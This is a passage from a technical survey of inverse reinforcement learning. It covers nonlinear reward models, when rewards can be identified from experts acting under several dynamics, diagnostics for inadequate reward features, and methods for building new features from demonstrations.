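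Here x and x′ are the feature lists of two states, β sets how widely rewards vary, and λᵢ sets how much feature i matters. If λᵢ is zero, the reward ignores that feature. If it is large, a small difference in the feature can go with a large difference in reward. The method learns these numbers along with the reward:

1. Pick a set of reference points, consisting of the feature lists of all demonstrated states and some random others.
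2. Treat the rewards at those points, β and every λᵢ as unknowns.
3. Use the kernel to interpolate the reward of every other state from the reference points.
4. Adjust the unknowns to make the demonstrations probable under the maximum entropy model, while favouring simple kernels and few relevant features.

The last step can get stuck at a poor solution, so Levine and colleagues restarted it from random points in some experiments.

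Their main test environment, objectworld, is a square grid scattered with coloured objects. The agent can step in four directions or stay, but 30 per cent of the time it moves in a different, randomly chosen direction. Each object has an inner and an outer colour. The true reward is positive where the agent is both within three cells of an object with outer colour 1 and within two cells of one with outer colour 2. It is negative where only the first condition holds, and zero everywhere else. The inner colours and any other outer colours do not affect the reward.

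The features give the distance to the nearest object with each inner colour and each outer colour, either as a number or as a set of yes-or-no thresholds. On a 32-by-32 grid with two colours, there are four numerical features or 128 thresholds. The thresholds include the two that define the true reward, but a weighted sum of the features still cannot express it, because the effect of being near colour 1 on the reward depends on the distance to colour 2.

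Levine and colleagues scored each recovered reward by how far its best policy falls short under the true reward, so zero is a perfect score. They tested each reward on the map where the method had learned it and on four new maps with the objects in different places, and repeated every test eight times.

With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, the Gaussian process method consistently found rewards that performed as well as the true one, even as distracting colours were added. Maximum entropy with a linear reward improved with more data but remained consistently worse, even with a prior that favours few non-zero weights. It did even worse when the features were plain distances, because the true reward is further from linear in those features.

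On the police highway, the linear methods performed almost as well as the Gaussian process method in training, but not on new roads. Levine and colleagues conclude that the linear methods had learned a reasonable reward for the training road but had not expressed it in the right features. When a person drove in place of the simulated expert, the Gaussian process method again recovered the intended policy more accurately than the others.

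Levine and colleagues chose these tasks to be hard for linear rewards. They expect linear methods to do about as well as their own when the true reward is linear in known features. Their method, like a neural network, cannot make up for a missing feature.

For states unlike any reference point, the Gaussian process predicts a reward close to zero. This is more cautious than a linear reward, which keeps rising along a longer corridor, but it is a default, not learned from the expert. The Gaussian process also provides a measure of uncertainty for such states. Levine and colleagues did not use this measure, but they suggested that a planner could avoid states where the reward is uncertain.

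### Observing the expert under several dynamics

If the reward may depend on the action, potential shaping causes another kind of failure. When the shaping in the five-cell corridor uses the expert's own values, the action "right" earns 0 in every cell and no action earns more. If the controls are then reversed, so that "right" moves the agent left, the shaped reward still makes "right" the best action in each of the first four cells. An agent starting in one of those cells therefore ends up in the first cell and earns nothing. A stored table of rewards for states and actions still reflects the old transition probabilities, so shaping is harmless when the dynamics change only if the user recomputes the shaping term with the new ones.

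An observer who also sees the expert with the controls reversed can rule this reward out, because the expert now presses "left". Two such environments can even determine the whole reward up to a constant, provided the expert is noisy in the maximum causal entropy sense and the observer knows its action probabilities. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that every reward consistent with such a policy π has the form given earlier for the feasible set, with λ log π(a|s) in place of the penalty −A(s,a):

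R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a)v(s′).

Here λ is the weight on the bonus for randomness, and v is again any function of the state. The corridor has 15 rewards, one for each of three actions in each of five cells. The expert's probabilities add up to 1 in each cell, so they provide only 10 independent numbers and leave the five values of v undetermined.

A second environment has its own policy, its own transition probabilities and its own free function, but the formula must produce the same rewards. In the corridor with reversed controls, this leaves no freedom except a constant:

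- Two rewards that both explain the expert in the normal corridor differ by a shaping term with some potential Φ. If they also explain the expert with reversed controls, the same difference must be a shaping term there, with some potential Ψ.
- The action "stay" has the same effect in both corridors, so (γ − 1)Φ(s) = (γ − 1)Ψ(s) in every cell, and the two potentials are equal.
- The action "right" leads one cell up in the normal corridor and one cell down in the other, so the potential must be the same at both destinations. In the first cell this gives Φ(2) = Φ(1), because the wall stops the agent. The second cell gives Φ(3) = Φ(1), and so on to the end.

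The potential is therefore constant, so the two rewards differ only by a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for the general case that a computer can run. The test uses a matrix with a row for each state and action and 2N columns, made from the identity matrix minus γ times the transition probabilities of each environment. Two experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2N − 1, which is 9 for the pair of corridors.

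A second environment is not always necessary. If the reward depends only on the state, a shaping term must be the same for "left", "stay" and "right", which forces the potential to be constant in the corridor. Knowing the noisy policy precisely in one corridor would then be enough to determine the reward.

Transfer can also succeed without fully determining the reward. According to Rolland and colleagues, every reward consistent with expert behaviour in two environments gives optimal behaviour in a third exactly when watching an expert there would not rule out any more rewards. In their windy gridworld, the wind changes independently of the agent's actions, so no number of experts can determine a reward that may depend on it. For instance, a bonus for every windy day raises the return of all policies equally. After four experts with different wind patterns, further experts did not narrow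 the reward, and the recovered reward gave optimal behaviour under a new pattern even though it still differed from the true one.

These results assume that the observer knows the experts' probabilities exactly. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) give an example where estimating them can lead to the wrong reward. The example has a good state and a bad state. Actions have no effect in one environment, and in the other a single action in the bad state slightly raises the chance of staying there. The rank test passes however small that effect is. But the experts act almost at random in both environments, so a reward with the opposite sign explains their behaviour almost perfectly. In a new environment where the agent can choose whether to leave the good state, the reversed reward favours leaving.

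Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the pass-or-fail test with an angle. The shaping terms that cannot be inferred from behaviour form a different set in each environment, and the angle θ measures how far apart the sets are for the two experts' environments. If both experts are within ε of optimal under the recovered reward, a policy optimized for that reward in any new environment falls short of the best true reward by at most a constant times ε/sin²(θ/2). For small angles, halving θ roughly quadruples this bound. The constant can be huge, since it grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ) for the usual entropy bonus.

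In the gridworld experiment, one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. With stronger winds, the angle was larger and the recovered reward transferred better to a south wind or to rearranged controls.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward recovered from a single expert transfers to sufficiently similar dynamics with a limited loss. This does not conflict with Skalse and Abate's negative result, because the guarantee allows a small loss of return and holds for rewards of limited size and a noisy expert who visits every state.

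### Choosing where to observe the expert

Demonstrations take effort to collect, so it matters which environments the expert demonstrates in. Villin and colleagues treat each environment as revealing only those directions in the space of reward weights along which a change would alter the expert's policy there. The larger the change in policy, the fewer demonstrations the learner needs. Directions that leave the policy unchanged, such as those that only add potential shaping, cannot be learned from any number of demonstrations in that environment.

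Their algorithm first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly asks for a demonstration in the environment that would reveal most about the directions that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. The bound on the loss in an environment outside the available set has two parts. One shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from directions that matter in the new environment but are hidden in all the available ones, so more data from those environments cannot reduce it.

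Villin and colleagues tested the algorithm on sets of 100 random mazes, each with three goals of different value. A version that skipped the initial cycle and chose mazes actively from the start needed 20 demonstrations to reach the same worst-case loss that cycling through the mazes reached with 100. The full algorithm caught up with this version after about 60 demonstrations.

The algorithm often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A noisy expert in such a maze moves at random, which shows that all the cells it can reach are worth the same. Likewise, if a wall cut off the corridor's fifth cell, the expert would move at random among the other four, while an agent rewarded by cell number would spend most of its time in the fourth.

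Another experiment used ten randomly generated environments for training and measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen ones. When the training environments differed from one another to varying degrees, the loss was 0.126 for active choice without the initial cycle, 0.196 for cycling and 0.244 for a single environment. When they were all about equally different, active choice was barely better than cycling (0.029 against 0.032), and a single environment had a loss of 0.182.

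### What these results assume about the features

All of this work assumes that the learner can express the true reward. Villin and colleagues guarantee this in their experiments by using a separate feature for each state and action. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume that the true reward belongs to the learner's reward class. Cao and colleagues remark that using features in place of states does not significantly change the problem, but this holds only if the features distinguish the states that the expert treats differently.

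Rolland and colleagues extend their rank test to rewards that are linear in given features, and point out that the reward is easier to identify with fewer features. In a model of a firm's investment with 400 states, the general test fails because the rank is 552 and must be 799. With three features (output, the remaining capital stock and new investment), the extended test passes and the method recovers the true weights of 1, 1 and −1.

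The extended test uses only the features and the transition probabilities, so it would give the same result if the firm also cared about something missing from the feature list. Deleting a feature that matters can even turn a fail into a pass. The method then identifies the best-fitting reward in the span of the features.

The diner from the previous section shows what happens when a learner combines environments with a feature missing. The true weights are −1 on price and 2 on quality, and each menu acts as an environment. A learner that has both features can recover these weights from two menus. On the first, the diner chooses between a cheap poor meal and an expensive good one, and the choices show that the weights add up to 1. On the second, both meals are poor and only the price differs, so the choices show that the weight on price is −1. The weight on quality must then be 2.

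With price as the only feature, the same two menus give weights of +1 and −1. If the learner pools equal numbers of choices from each, the diner picks the expensive meal half the time and the fitted weight is zero. The fitted weight is +0.47 if three times as many choices come from the menu with the good meal.

### Tests with deliberately wrong features

In *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026) combine environments in this way and test what happens when the features are wrong. In their problem, a leader sets up the environment in which a follower acts, and the leader sees the follower's behaviour but not its reward. Each time the leader changes the environment, the follower adapts, which gives the leader a demonstration under new dynamics.

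The leader estimates weights w₁, w₂ and so on, one set for each environment, and combines them by solving

(Σ₁ + Σ₂ + … + Σ_K) w = Σ₁w₁ + Σ₂w₂ + … + Σ_K w_K.

The matrix Σ_k measures how much the follower's choice of action in environment k affects the features it will accumulate. Each environment's estimate therefore gets the most weight in the directions that can be learned from that environment. Kusaka and colleagues prove that the solution equals the true weights, up to a constant in the reward, if the true reward is linear in known features and every direction that does more than add a constant can be learned from the environments together. With price as the only feature, Σ is 0.197 for each of the two menus, so the equation becomes 0.393w = 0.197 − 0.197 and again gives w = 0.

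With limited data, the method also discards directions in which Σ is close to zero, because the estimates there are mostly noise.

The main test uses a simulated building with eight zones. The leader chooses insulation and airflow, and the follower runs the heating and cooling. The follower's true reward penalises the squared temperature deviation in each zone, with weights that differ greatly between zones. The table gives the leader's return, where less negative is better.

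| Features available to the leader's method | Leader's return |
|---|---|
| Correct features | −129.59 |
| True reward also contains products of two zones' temperatures, features only squares | −128.40 to −129.45 |
| Three largest temperature weights fixed at their true values | −141.43 |
| Three weights that the behaviour reveals least fixed at wrong values | −129.94 |
| Two unnecessary features added | −131.84 |
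| Five unnecessary features added | −130.92 |
| No estimate (leader ignores how the follower will adapt) | −153.21 |

The wrong functional form did not measurably reduce the leader's return, and unnecessary features reduced it only a little. But the leader's return is a poor measure of the recovered reward's accuracy. In the test with products of temperatures, a leader that knew the follower's true reward scored between −155.81 and −171.38, well below the leader with the wrong features. Kusaka and colleagues explain that the exact calculation produced extremely steep gradients and became unstable, while discarding the poorly revealed directions kept the estimated gradients moderate.

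The tests with fixed weights are also less severe than they appear, because none gave a wrong value to a weight that strongly shapes the follower's behaviour. The wrong values were 1, 1 and 1 instead of 8, 3 and 8, but those weights were in directions that the method largely discards. The experimenters fixed the three largest weights, which make up about 80 per cent of the total, at their correct values. That test limited what the method could adjust but did not make the reward wrong.

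## Detecting inadequate features from the demonstrations

Someone who has only the demonstrations cannot calculate the residual, because that requires the true reward. They can, however, compare the expert's choices with those the fitted reward predicts. A mismatch shows that part of the model is wrong, but the features can be inadequate even when the choices match.

### Testing the fit

Suppose the diner chooses 100 times from the menu of A, B and C, and price is the only listed feature. The fitted model then predicts equal numbers of B and C.

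| Meal | Observed | Predicted by the best fit | (Observed − predicted)² / predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| B | 66 | 37.5 | 21.66 |
| C | 9 | 37.5 | 21.66 |

The last column adds up to the chi-squared statistic, about 43. *Chi-squared goodness of fit test* (Shier, 2004) gives its degrees of freedom as the number of classes, minus the number of parameters estimated from the data, minus one, which here is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. If the model is correct, a statistic with one degree of freedom exceeds 3.84 in 5 per cent of samples and 43 in fewer than one in ten billion. Twenty choices would usually be enough to detect this fault.

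If the menu has only A and B, there are 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 degrees of freedom, so no test can find the fault, however many choices the diner makes. The test is also unreliable when predicted counts are very small, so Shier recommends combining classes until each has a predicted count of at least three to five. But combining B and C because both are expensive would again leave only two classes and hide the error, so options with identical features should stay separate.

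Demonstrations from varied situations can reveal a missing feature that could go undetected in a single situation. Suppose the diner makes 50 choices between A and B, and another 50 between A and C. The single weight that best fits both sets is zero, as in the previous section. It predicts 25 expensive meals from each menu, but the diner typically picks about 37 from the first and 13 from the second. The chi-squared statistic is then about 21, again on one degree of freedom. A thousand more choices between A and B would not have revealed the missing feature. A new situation reveals it only if it changes how that feature varies with the listed ones.

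The fitted weights can be correct even when the test fails. With D on the menu, the fitted weight on price is −1, its true value, but 100 typical choices give a chi-squared of about 58 on two degrees of freedom.

### How much of the behaviour the features explain

With enough data, almost any model of human behaviour fails a goodness-of-fit test. Skalse and Abate point out that the relationship between people's preferences and their behaviour is much more complex than the standard behavioural models. The size of the misfit is therefore more useful than the rejection itself.

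Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, propose a measure from economics that applies here too:

completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error).

The baseline is a naive rule, such as predicting every option equally often. A lookup table that predicts from the past frequencies in each distinct situation gives an estimate of the lowest achievable error. The naive rule, the table and the fitted reward model are all scored on data held back from the fitting. The table does not use rewards, so its error shows only how predictable the behaviour is from the recorded variables.

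For the diner with A, B and C, error is measured by the negative log-probability of each choice. The baseline error is 1.099, the price-only model's is 1.080 and the lowest achievable is 0.832. The model's completeness is 7 per cent, so it leaves nearly all the predictable behaviour unexplained.

If the records showed only the price of each chosen meal, the same model would be 100 per cent complete, because no model could predict better from those records. Completeness therefore helps distinguish two problems that need different solutions. When completeness is low, the model is missing predictive information in the recorded variables. When it is high but the predictions are still poor, the remaining error comes from noise or from variables that nobody recorded. Fudenberg and colleagues found both situations in experimental economics. The best model they tested of how people imitate random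 sequences was only 24 per cent complete, while a standard theory of choice between gambles was 95 per cent complete despite a large prediction error.

The lookup table needs many observations of each state. When states rarely repeat, Fudenberg and colleagues recommend methods such as kernel regression that assume similar states have similar outcomes.

A high score also means little if the model could have fitted any behaviour. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, test for this by fitting the model to randomly generated behaviour and averaging the remaining error as a share of the baseline's error. They call this average restrictiveness, and it is zero for a model that fits all the random behaviour perfectly. The theory of gambles that fits real data so well also fits random data well, although it has only three parameters.

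Anyone planning to collect demonstrations can do the same before involving an expert, by simulating experts with random preferences in the planned situations and fitting the reward to each. On the menu of A and B, the price-only model fits every simulated diner, so its restrictiveness is zero. A good fit to a real diner is therefore no evidence that the features are adequate.

### Refitting to part of the data

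Another test compares weights instead of predictions, so it does not require repeated situations. Under the noisily optimal model, removing an option from the menu should not change the relative probabilities of the others, and should therefore leave the weights the same.

Fitting the diner's 100 choices gives a weight on price of 0.41. Refitting without the nine choices of C gives 0.97, and refitting without the choices of B instead gives −1.02. Even the smaller change is about five times its standard error under the fitted model. *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model* (Hausman and McFadden, 1981) turns such a change into a chi-squared statistic by scaling it with the difference between the covariance matrices of the two fits.

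They applied the test to 1,408 American households, each with an electric clothes dryer, a gas dryer or no dryer. Refitting the model without the households that had no dryer left the weight on purchase price unchanged but almost tripled the weight on running costs. The rate at which households seemed to discount future savings fell from about 120 per cent a year to about 40 per cent. The test statistic was 20.9 on six degrees of freedom, which rejects the model beyond the 99 per cent level.

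Hausman and McFadden stress that a rejection may be due to the wrong choice model, the wrong variables or both. In their example, households may see the two kinds of dryer as close substitutes, which the choice model does not allow for. Any test of a fitted reward has the same ambiguity, because the prediction depends on both the features and the behavioural model.

### Inferring confidence along with the weights

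Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, build the test into the inference. Their robot learns from people who move its arm, and it assumes that they choose a trajectory ξ with probability

P(ξ|w,β) = exp(−β w·Φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(−β w·Φ(ξ′)).

Here Φ(ξ) is the total of each feature along the trajectory ξ, and the sum runs over the alternative trajectories ξ′. The minus sign appears because w·Φ is a cost, so people prefer low values. The number β sets how consistently they choose low-cost trajectories, from choosing at random when β is zero to always choosing a trajectory with the lowest cost as β goes to infinity.

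Most methods fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues treat it as unknown, and call it situational confidence. The robot keeps a joint probability b(w,β) for every combination of weights and confidence, and updates it after each demonstration:

b′(w,β) = P(ξ|w,β) b(w,β) / Σ P(ξ|w′,β′) b(w′,β′),

where the sum runs over all combinations w′ and β′. If some weights explain the demonstration, probability gathers on those weights at a high β. If none do, the demonstration looks random whatever the weights, and the probability spreads over all of them at the lowest values of β. The robot raises a flag when the most probable β is below a threshold for every w. It can then ask for clarification or ignore the input. An ordinary Bayesian posterior gives no such warning.

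Doubling w and halving β gives the same probabilities, so β can be interpreted only if the length of w is fixed. Bobu and colleagues set it to 1. In the diner's case, β is then the length of the fitted weights before they are rescaled. It is √5, or about 2.24, when the features include both price and quality, and 0.43 when they include only price. On the menu of A and B, β is 1 even though the weight has the wrong sign. Because β also depends on how the features are scaled, no single threshold suits every problem, and Bobu and colleagues suggest calibrating the threshold with a few simulated trajectories.

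### Demonstrations on a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a seven-jointed robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The features were the efficiency of the motion, the distance to the table and the distance to the laptop. The algorithm considered 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and approximated the set of alternatives with 1,500 sampled trajectories.

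When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the correct weights. The other two came too close to the laptop. They lowered the most probable β for all 12 together to about 1, compared with 100 for a good single demonstration, but the weights were still correct.

When people instead tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which no feature measured, the method spread the probability over all the weights at low β, as it is meant to. Pooling the 12 demonstrations moved even more of the probability to the lowest values of β.

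The same instruction from a different starting position produced a false answer. Some people's paths away from their bodies also led away from the laptop, and from one such path the algorithm inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other people's paths went straight past the laptop, and one of these gave a low β. All 12 demonstrations together gave fairly low confidence, with a slight preference for the laptop. The missing feature was detectable only because some paths led away from the body without also leading away from the laptop.

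The fourth task was to keep the cup close to the table, and the feature list included the cup's distance from the table. The cost adds up this distance at every moment, so the best trajectory lowers the cup to the table at once. Most people lowered it gradually, which the algorithm treated as noise. The algorithm could not identify the weights from one demonstration, but it could from all 12 together. Low confidence after a single demonstration can therefore mean that people and the designer disagree about what a good movement is, even when they care about the same quantity.

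### Corrections during the task

A person can also push the arm while it is moving. The robot then has to decide within moments whether to learn from the push, and the full joint update is too slow. Bobu and colleagues estimate β from how efficient the push was:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)).

Here u is the push, and u\* is the smallest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount. The number k is the dimension of the push, and λ is the assumed cost of effort. Someone who wants the cup nearer the table pushes straight down, so u is close to u\* and β̂ is large. Someone who wants to tilt the cup may also lower it slightly, but very inefficiently, so β̂ is small. The robot then updates its weights by

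w ← w − αp(Φ(new trajectory) − Φ(old trajectory)),

where α is a step size and p is the estimated probability that the listed features explain the push. If p is zero, the weights stay as they were.

To calibrate p, Bobu and colleagues recorded single pushes from 12 more people, who each tried to change a specified feature. They then estimated β̂ with different feature lists, so the same push could count as explained or unexplained. β̂ was significantly higher when the list contained the feature the person meant to change (p-value = 0.0017).

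A user study with another 12 people compared this method with one that learns fully from every push. The robot either carried the cup too high or held it at the wrong angle, and its feature list either included or lacked the quantity that needed correcting. When the feature was missing, estimating β brought the final trajectory significantly closer to the desired one (p = 0.001) and made the weights move around less (p = 0.0025). When the feature was present, the two methods did not differ significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method, but they did not find that the robot completed or understood the task better. The method prevents the robot from learning something false, but it cannot add the missing feature.

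### What a low or high β can mean

Bobu and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their method is that a wrong feature list can still explain the input fairly well, so that misspecification looks like slight noise. This is more likely when the reward class is more expressive, because some reward in a large class will usually fit any one demonstration. They propose collecting more data from more varied situations, until no single wrong reward can explain all of it. They also acknowledge that a low β doesn't show whether the features are inadequate or the behavioural model is wrong. Their experiments cover only simple motions with a few features.

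When the features are learned from data, a low β can also occur because the robot has the right feature but computes it wrongly. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu et al., 2023) describes a robot that learned a feature while a vase stood on a laptop. If the laptop moves and the vase does not, the robot cannot tell which object the feature should follow. A robot that responded to every low β by adding a new feature would accumulate near-duplicates, which make spurious correlations more likely.

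A single β also doesn't show which features the expert attended to. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β and use how much the feature varies to estimate whether the demonstrators were controlling it. People who carefully keep a cup upright produce similar tilts every time, while their distance to a laptop they ignore varies widely. To decide what counts as wide, Merker and colleagues simulate robots that do and do not optimise each feature. This method can detect a neglected feature only if it is already on the list. It also cannot show whether the demonstrators were indifferent to the laptop or just focused on the cup. When a feature's β is zero, every value of its weight makes the demonstrations equally likely, so the weight can only be learned by asking the demonstrators.

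### Estimating how much the records leave out

Researchers working from medical records often cannot ask the expert, and the records may not include the missing quantity. Benac and colleagues therefore assume that the recorded decisions were close to optimal, and calculate the smallest change to the reward that would make those decisions look optimal. In their example, where blood pressure was not recorded, the change would favour treatment A for the quarter of patients who received it.

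Their method gives each patient, or more generally each trajectory n, its own adjustment:

rₙ(x,a) = r̄(x,a) + Σₖ κ(x,μₖ) zₙ,ₖ,ₐ.

The recorded state is x, and r̄ is a reward shared by all trajectories and represented by a neural network. The points μₖ are spread over the recorded states, and κ(x,μₖ) is close to 1 when x is near μₖ and falls towards 0 as x moves away. zₙ,ₖ,ₐ is a bonus or penalty for taking action a near μₖ in trajectory n. It stays the same throughout the trajectory, like a fact about the patient that the doctor knows but the record omits.

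Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning first fits the shared reward with every z at zero, so that the recorded variables explain as much as they can. The method then freezes that reward and adjusts each z to explain the remaining actions, with a penalty on the total size of the z values. Their average size per trajectory estimates how much is missing.

Benac and colleagues tested the method on simulated navigation, a simulator of brain-tumour treatment, and 1,684 intensive-care stays in which doctors treated low blood pressure. The table gives the percentage of expert actions that the model predicts correctly. For navigation, this percentage covers only the places where the hidden information matters.

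| Task and recorded information | Ordinary IRL | With adjustments | Average size of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one hidden turn | 67.9 | 99.6 | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two turns, same hidden cause | 59.6 | 98.4 | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two turns, separate hidden causes | 59.4 | 97.1 | 2.7 |
| Tumour, all but one variable | 93.7 | 97.7 | 0.54 |
| Tumour, time and two tissue measurements | 91.7 | 97.2 | 0.91 |
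| Tumour, time only | 87.9 | 96.3 | 1.65 |
| Intensive care, all recorded variables | 63.2 | 89.4 | 5.63 |
| Intensive care, time and weak predictors | 55.2 | 90.7 | 13.56 |
| Intensive care, time only | 54.8 | 90.2 | 13.66 |

The size of the adjustment z increases with the amount of hidden information. Two turns with the same hidden cause need about as much adjustment as one turn, and two separate causes need more than twice as much. Hiding more of the tumour data increases z, while adding weak predictors to the intensive-care data hardly changes it. The adjustments also show where information is lacking. When only time is recorded in the tumour simulator, ordinary IRL mispredicts treatment around months 3, 9 and 22, and the largest adjustments fall near those months.

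The improved accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method fits each z to the same actions it then predicts, and a large enough z could encode the whole sequence. How small the adjustments can be is more informative, but their size can be compared only between fits with the same settings. Benac and colleagues also expect the method to become difficult to use when the state has many variables.

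With all variables recorded, the remaining 5.63 in the intensive-care result may reflect what doctors saw at the bedside, or it may reflect their disagreements or mistakes. Benac and colleagues assume the first explanation. Their method also cannot detect that the user's feature list omits the right variable when the record contains it, because the neural network can already use that variable.

A simpler sign of missing information is that earlier states and actions help predict the expert's next action even when the current recorded state is known.

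*Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats dependence on earlier observations as a sign that the current observation lacks information. An expert's actions can show the same dependence. In the navigation task with one hidden cause, the direction of the first turn predicts the direction of the second, but the recorded position does not. When the turns have separate hidden causes, the first does not predict the second, so this test would miss the omitted information.

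### A sequence of checks

The steps below start with the checks that take the least effort. At most steps, the expert's mistakes could explain the result instead of inadequate features, and steps 3, 5 and 6 help to rule that out.

1. Run the linear program on the recorded choices, leaving some tolerance for slips. If no weights pass, the features cannot make all the choices optimal together. The cause may be the features, a mistake by the expert or an error in the transition probabilities.
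2. Fit the reward and compare predicted with observed choices, situation by situation. A failure means that the features or the behavioural model are wrong.
3. Look at choices between options that have the same features, both immediately and later on. An expert who is merely clumsy picks them about equally often. A strong preference, such as 66 choices of B against 9 of C, points to something the features leave out, unless it is only a habit.
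4. Train a flexible predictor on all the recorded variables and test it on choices held back from the fitting. If it does much better than the fitted reward, the records contain something the reward does not use, or the expert does not plan as the behavioural model assumes. If it does no better, the remaining errors come from noise or from unrecorded information.
5. Put the same expert in the same situation again. Choices that change at random suggest clumsiness. If they stay the same but differ between situations that look identical in the records, the expert is using unrecorded information. Where repetition is impossible, the method of Benac and colleagues estimates how much information would be needed, on the assumption that the expert is competent.
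6. Refit the reward to different groups of situations. Under the noisily optimal model, a clumsier expert shrinks all the weights in the same proportion, so compare their signs and ratios. If these change by more than sampling error, a feature is probably missing or has the wrong form.
7. Fit the reward to simulated experts with random preferences in the same situations. If it fits them well too, passing the earlier checks means little, and the expert needs to demonstrate in situations where quantities that used to vary together come apart.

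## Improving the features

The checks above can show that a feature list is inadequate, but they don't produce a better one. New features can come from combining the old ones, from selecting among a large set of candidates, from a neural network that takes the raw state as input, or from a person. The first three methods only rework the recorded state, so if nobody recorded the patients' blood pressure, they can at best find something that varies with it.

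### Building features from the demonstrations

On the police highway, the missing feature is the conjunction "fast and police near". With a weight of 1 on "fast" and −2 on the conjunction, the reward is 1 for speeding on the open road and −1 for speeding near police. The conjunction is hard to find because there are so many candidates. Choi and Kim's version of the highway has 31 yes-or-no components, and a conjunction can require each one to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, which gives 3³¹ possible conjunctions, or about 600 trillion.

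An early method, MMPBoost, finds new features by comparing two paths. Levine and colleagues describe how it works:

1. Fit a linear reward to the current features.
2. Compute the best path under that reward, adjusted to favour paths that differ from the expert's.
3. Train a classifier, such as a small decision tree, to tell the states on this path from the states on the expert's path.
4. Add the classifier's output to the feature list and repeat.

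In the corridor with the prize in the third cell, the computed path might first go to the right-hand end. The classifier then learns the feature "beyond the third cell", which receives a negative weight. The next path goes left, and the classifier learns the feature "before the third cell". If both features have a weight of −1, the rewards are (−1, −1, 0, −1, −1), and the expert's policy is the only optimal one.

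The corridor has no irrelevant features, but the highway has many. Some of these differ between the two paths by chance, so the classifier can build features from them.

Levine, Popovic and Koltun (2010) instead build logical conjunctions from a large collection of simple components. Their algorithm, FIRL, alternates between finding a reward and finding features for it:

1. Give every state its own reward. Choose these rewards so that the demonstrated actions are optimal, while staying as close as possible to what the current features can express.
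2. Fit a regression tree to the rewards. The tree sorts states by asking yes-or-no questions about the components, and predicts one reward for all the states that end at the same leaf.
3. Prune the tree. As Budhraja and Oates (2016), in *Neuroevolution-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this step, the algorithm selects a smaller sub-tree that fits the rewards nearly as well.
4. Turn each leaf into a feature, namely the conjunction of answers that leads to it, and repeat.

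Levine and colleagues tested both methods on the "lawful" driver, who avoids speeding in the right lane, and on an "outlaw", who avoids speeding near police. They also ran two versions of MMPBoost that started from a single feature, either the indicator for the lowest speed or the one for the middle lane, and could add the other features only through the classifier. MMPBoost builds on MMP, a linear method. "Distance" measures how far the learned policy's feature expectations are from the expert's.

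| Method | Lawful: actions mispredicted | Lawful: distance | Lawful: speed | Outlaw: actions mispredicted | Outlaw: distance | Outlaw: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.410 | 0% | 0 | 2.375 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 | 24.2% | 0.027 | 2.376 |
| MMPBoost, from speed | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 | 24.8% | 0.073 | 2.538 |
| MMPBoost, from lane | 25.6% | 0.086 | 1.503 | 25.6% | 0.067 | 1.795 |
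| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 | 26.7% | 0.090 | 1.056 |
| MMP | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 | 27.2% | 0.096 | 1.056 |

Average speed is misleading here because MMPBoost started from speed matches the lawful driver's average exactly, yet Levine and colleagues saw the resulting policy speed in the right lane at times. Its policy for the outlaw driver often sped near police cars. MMPBoost's misprediction rate is also only about a percentage point higher than FIRL's. The methods differ more clearly in the distance between feature expectations. Levine and colleagues suggest that FIRL does better because it uses the reward in every state, while MMPBoost's classifier uses only two paths.

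The leaves of a tree don't overlap, so each state in FIRL has exactly one active feature. Choi and Kim removed this restriction in 2013. They place a prior on conjunctions that favours short lists built from few components, then sample lists at random, keeping changes more often when they make the demonstrations more probable. On a 32-by-32 objectworld, the grid of coloured objects described earlier, FIRL produced 21 features and their method produced four:

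| Weight | The feature is 1 when |
|---|---|
| 8.61 | colour 1 is within 3 cells and colour 2 is within 2 |
| −11.53 | colour 1 is within 3 cells and colour 2 is not within 2 |
| −7.29 | the same, and colour 3 is within 9 cells |
| 0.51 | colour 3 is not within 9 cells |

In this version the true reward is 1 under the first condition, −2 under the second and 0 elsewhere. The method found both conditions that matter, but it also made the recovered reward depend on colour 3, which has no effect on the true reward. A state near colour 1 but not colour 2 has a recovered reward of −18.82 or −11.02, depending on where the nearest object of colour 3 is. A reader of the list can spot and question this, which is harder with the Gaussian-process method because its features remain implicit. On the highway, Choi and Kim's method beat FIRL and did slightly worse than the Gaussian-process method. In objectworld,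 it beat both when the expert took random actions a fifth of the time.

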